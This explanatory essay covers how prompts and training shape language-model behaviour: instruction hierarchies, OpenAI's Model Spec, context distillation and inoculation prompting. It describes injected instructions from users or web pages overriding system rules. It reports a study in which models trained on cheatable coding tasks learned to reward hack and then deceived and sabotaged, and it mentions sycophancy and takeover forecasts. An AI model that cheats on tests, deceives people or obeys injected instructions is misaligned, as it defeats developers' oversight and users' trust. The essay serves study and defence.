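Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other participant, put it above 50%. These estimates are of AI capability, so they are not directly comparable to Christiano's estimate of a takeover, but a lower chance of such systems also lowers the risk that they take control soon.

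The two debaters also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. The history of sycophancy is a reason for caution about that impression, because people's ratings reward a pleasant manner regardless of what produces it. But flattering a user or rewriting a program to fit a bad test is much less extreme than seizing control. Christiano's conclusion therefore also depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable, and on whether training gives it goals it would pursue against people's wishes.

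## How do training and prompting work together?

Prompts work well on chat assistants partly because developers train the assistants to follow instructions. InstructGPT, for example, responded better than GPT-3 to a request for respectful text. Developers now train models on which instruction to follow when two conflict. They also use prompts during training, either to produce behaviour they want to make permanent or to control what a model learns from flawed examples.

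### Ranking instructions

A deployed assistant's context contains text from people with different levels of authority. A shop's system prompt may forbid discounts above 10%, a customer may claim to be the manager, and a web page the assistant opens may contain a stranger's instructions. All of this text reaches the model as tokens, so the model has to learn whose instructions take priority.

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) ranks system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. The researchers split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher-level one, they trained the model to answer as if the lower-level one were not there.

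They compared this training with stating the ranking in a system message, which told the model to disregard any lower-level instruction that conflicted with a higher one. Training worked far better, though adding the message to the trained model sometimes helped a little more. A ranking that exists only in a prompt is another instruction, so it works only if the model already gives the system message more weight than a user's message saying to ignore it.

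Preference training can also teach a model to rank instructions by priority. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of instruction and about 8,700 training examples in which two levels conflict. In each example, the preferred answer obeys the higher level and the rejected one does not. An earlier stage of supervised fine-tuning uses mostly prompts without conflicts, so the model also learns to follow all five levels when they agree.

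A model that has only learned to refuse can appear to have learned the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of reinforcement learning tasks designed to avoid such shortcuts. Training GPT-5-Mini on them raised its average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness on general safety tests improved.

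The result still depends on which conflicts the training covers. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which two instructions set different goals. For example, a system prompt might ask the model to translate the user's message while the user asks for a poem. Adding such cases made two open-weight models follow the hierarchy better on realistic tasks they had not trained on, even though few real conversations look like the added examples.

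### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its current ranking of instructions, which it calls the chain of command, in the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the October 29, 2026 version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and says the chain of command is fundamentally the same.

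Developers' instructions outrank users' under the chain of command, but much depends on how firm each of OpenAI's own rules is. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes three main cases.

| Kind of rule | Example | Can developers and users change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Do not help anyone make a bomb | No |
| User-level default | Be truthful and objective | Yes, but only with an explicit instruction |
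| Guideline | Use a suitable tone | Yes, and the model may infer the preference from context |

A user who asks to be roasted should get insults, because the request outranks the default against abuse. But the model should not slant its answers because a user seems to hold a political view. The October version removes most of the detailed style rules but keeps this distinction between what a user requests and what the model guesses the user would like to hear.

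It also moves the rule about controlling side effects from the top level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. New text covers what the model should do when its instructions don't cover a situation. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret sending it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

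OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short conversations to test how well models followed an earlier version. In one, the developer's message tells the assistant to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. The assistant should write one. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o arose because OpenAI wrote some of the rules after training that model. These were everyday conversations in which users were not trying to trick the model, so compliance could well be lower when they are.

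### Moving a prompt into the parameters

Developers can make the effect of a prompt permanent through context distillation. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They had a prompt of 14 example conversations, about 4,600 words in all, that made a base model act as a helpful assistant but took up much of the space in its context. The procedure has four steps:

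1. Write a prompt $s$ that produces the behaviour.
2. Run the model with $s$ in front of many different messages $q$, and record its answers or its token probabilities.
3. Delete $s$ from the records.
4. Train the model to respond to $q$ alone as it did to $s$ and $q$ together.

If $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, the training minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s, q; \theta_0)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q; \theta)\big)\Big]$$

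Suppose a model admits uncertainty on some question 90% of the time with the prompt and 30% of the time without it. If we count only whether the model admits uncertainty, the loss starts at 0.79 and reaches zero when the unprompted rate is also 90%. Askell and colleagues found that the distilled model did about as well as the prompted one. Anthropic used a similar technique to produce the better answers in its near-copy experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.

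Distillation aims only to copy the prompted behaviour, including its mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning can start from similarly steered behaviour and improve on it. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen reasoning model that was good at mathematics but often abandoned correct answers to factual questions as it reasoned. Starting its reasoning with about three tokens from another model's direct answer raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, from 18.9% to 20.7%. The researchers then used such openings in some of the attempts during reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The trained model scored 28.3% without any supplied opening. It had learned to give a direct answer first and then reconsider it, and its performance in mathematics did not decline.

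A newer method writes the effect of examples into the weights without ordinary training. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, a frontier model edits the weights of a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The editor receives 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming opposites or adding seven to a number, and can inspect and overwrite any weight. It can run the small model up to 50 times, but software blocks training code. Most editors measured how the examples shifted the small model's internal activations, then changed the weights to add the same shift permanently.

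With no examples in its prompt, the unedited model got almost nothing right. After editing, it averaged between 88.5% and 93.0%, depending on the editor. The original model scored 89.3% with all 16 examples in its context, and context distillation reached 88.0%. The editing averages exclude runs that the editors did not finish; with every run counted, the range is 80.5% to 92.6%. The editors also made up extra examples from their own knowledge. When editors could use only the 16 given examples, the model edited by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 79.5%, compared with 85.5% to 87.5% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

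The edits were often fragile. Fable's typical edit changed only about 8,500 of the model's 494 million parameters and depended on the exact format of the prompt. When the researchers reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy fell to 13%, while the original model with examples in its context still scored 89%. Telling an editor in advance that it would be scored on four wordings raised average accuracy across them from 32% to 78%, but lowered accuracy on the original wording from 93% to 84%.

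All these methods end by changing the weights $\theta$. A customer of a closed model can record the answers that a good prompt produces, but can train the model on them only if the provider offers fine-tuning, which OpenAI is withdrawing. The customer can train an open-weight model on those answers, but then has to run that model in place of the closed one.

### Instructions used only in training

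Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with the prompt. Inoculation prompting does roughly the reverse. The developer trains the model on data that shows an unwanted behaviour, adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to the training prompts, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The model then shows the behaviour less often than it would after training on the same data without the instruction.

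*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) gives a harmless example. Every answer in a training set is in Spanish and capital letters, but the developer wants the model to learn only the capitals. If the developer adds "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English.

This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an answer is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the model would begin in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it, the instruction lowers the loss on that opening from 4.6 to 0.1. Training then has little left to correct, so it changes the model's usual choice of language less.

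MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the method on reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took coding exercises from Anthropic's training and trained a model on ones it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in unrelated tests. When the researchers changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable, this wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

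Their explanation is that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens the association. The data and rewards were the same in both cases, so the line in the prompt changed what the model learned from them. The line did not stop the cheating, so a developer who wants programs that don't cheat still has to fix the exercises.

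### Optimising both in turn

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between improving the prompt and training the model's parameters. GEPA, the prompt optimiser, finds several good prompts for the current model. The model then attempts each training problem with all of them, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that score above the average for that problem. After six parameter updates, GEPA searches again, starting from the previous prompts.

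The main experiments used Qwen3 8B. The table gives its accuracy on HoVer-hard, where it checks claims against several articles, and on CodeIO, where it predicts a program's output.

| Method | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 2.6% | 22.8% |
| Optimised prompt only | 10.1% | 30.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| Prompt optimised once, then reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 41.5% |
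| Both in turn | 22.9% | 43.7% |

A good prompt at the start made no lasting difference, because reinforcement learning eventually taught the model the same things. A longer search for that prompt didn't help either. When Tiwari and colleagues gave the single prompt search as large a budget as the alternating method used for all its searches, the model scored 18.5% on HoVer-hard after 300 updates, compared with 18.7% after the shorter search.

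The prompt and the parameters had adapted to each other. In a separate test on HoVer-hard, the jointly trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt but 17.9% with one that GEPA had optimised for the original model. With the plain original prompt it scored only 11.6%, below the 16.4% of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Anyone who deploys such a model therefore has to supply its prompt too. In mathematics, though, the trained parameters provided almost all the improvement.

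Prompts can also help training get started. On an artificial pathfinding puzzle, the model almost never succeeded at first, so reinforcement learning had little to reinforce and made no progress for about 250 updates. GEPA could learn from written feedback on where each path went wrong. Its prompts soon produced a few successes, and the alternating method began to improve after about 50 updates.

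Because some of what the model had learned was stored in the prompts, its parameters changed less, and its KL divergence from the original model was up to 70% lower at the same accuracy. This left the model better able to learn new tasks. After training on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, a model made no progress when it was then trained on HoVer-hard, while a model trained with the alternating method learned HoVer-hard nearly as well as the original model did.

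The method needs extra attempts to score the prompts, and each update on CodeIO took about twice as long. But it needed fewer updates, and on both HoVer-hard and CodeIO it matched the best result of reinforcement learning with about half as many total attempts. By comparison, GRPO added little to the best context method in Mirtaheri and colleagues' test, probably in part because the training in that test was much shorter.

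### What the provider and the deployer each supply

Someone who deploys a closed model cannot alternate in this way, so two organisations split the work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's description, in which the company sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work.

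A model's provider can train and test habits that should hold in every conversation, such as honesty or ignoring commands hidden in a web page. It does not know an airline's refund rules, or that the airline raised its baggage fee on Tuesday. The airline can put both in the system prompt and correct them the same day, whereas a fee trained into the parameters would, once it changed, stay wrong until the next training run. The airline, not the provider, can also see whether a booking went through, so it has to return that result to the model.

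Some rules are too important to leave to prompting and training. A model that follows the Spec in 87% of simple test conversations will sometimes ignore a developer's limit on refunds. The airline can put the limit in the prompt so the assistant explains it correctly, and also have the payment software reject larger refunds.

The split between the provider's training and the deployer's prompting causes the most difficulty when the provider replaces the model. The deployer's facts and rules remain valid, but the prompt's wording may need to be retuned. A deployer who has saved the test cases and feedback used to develop the prompt can rerun a prompt search on the new model.
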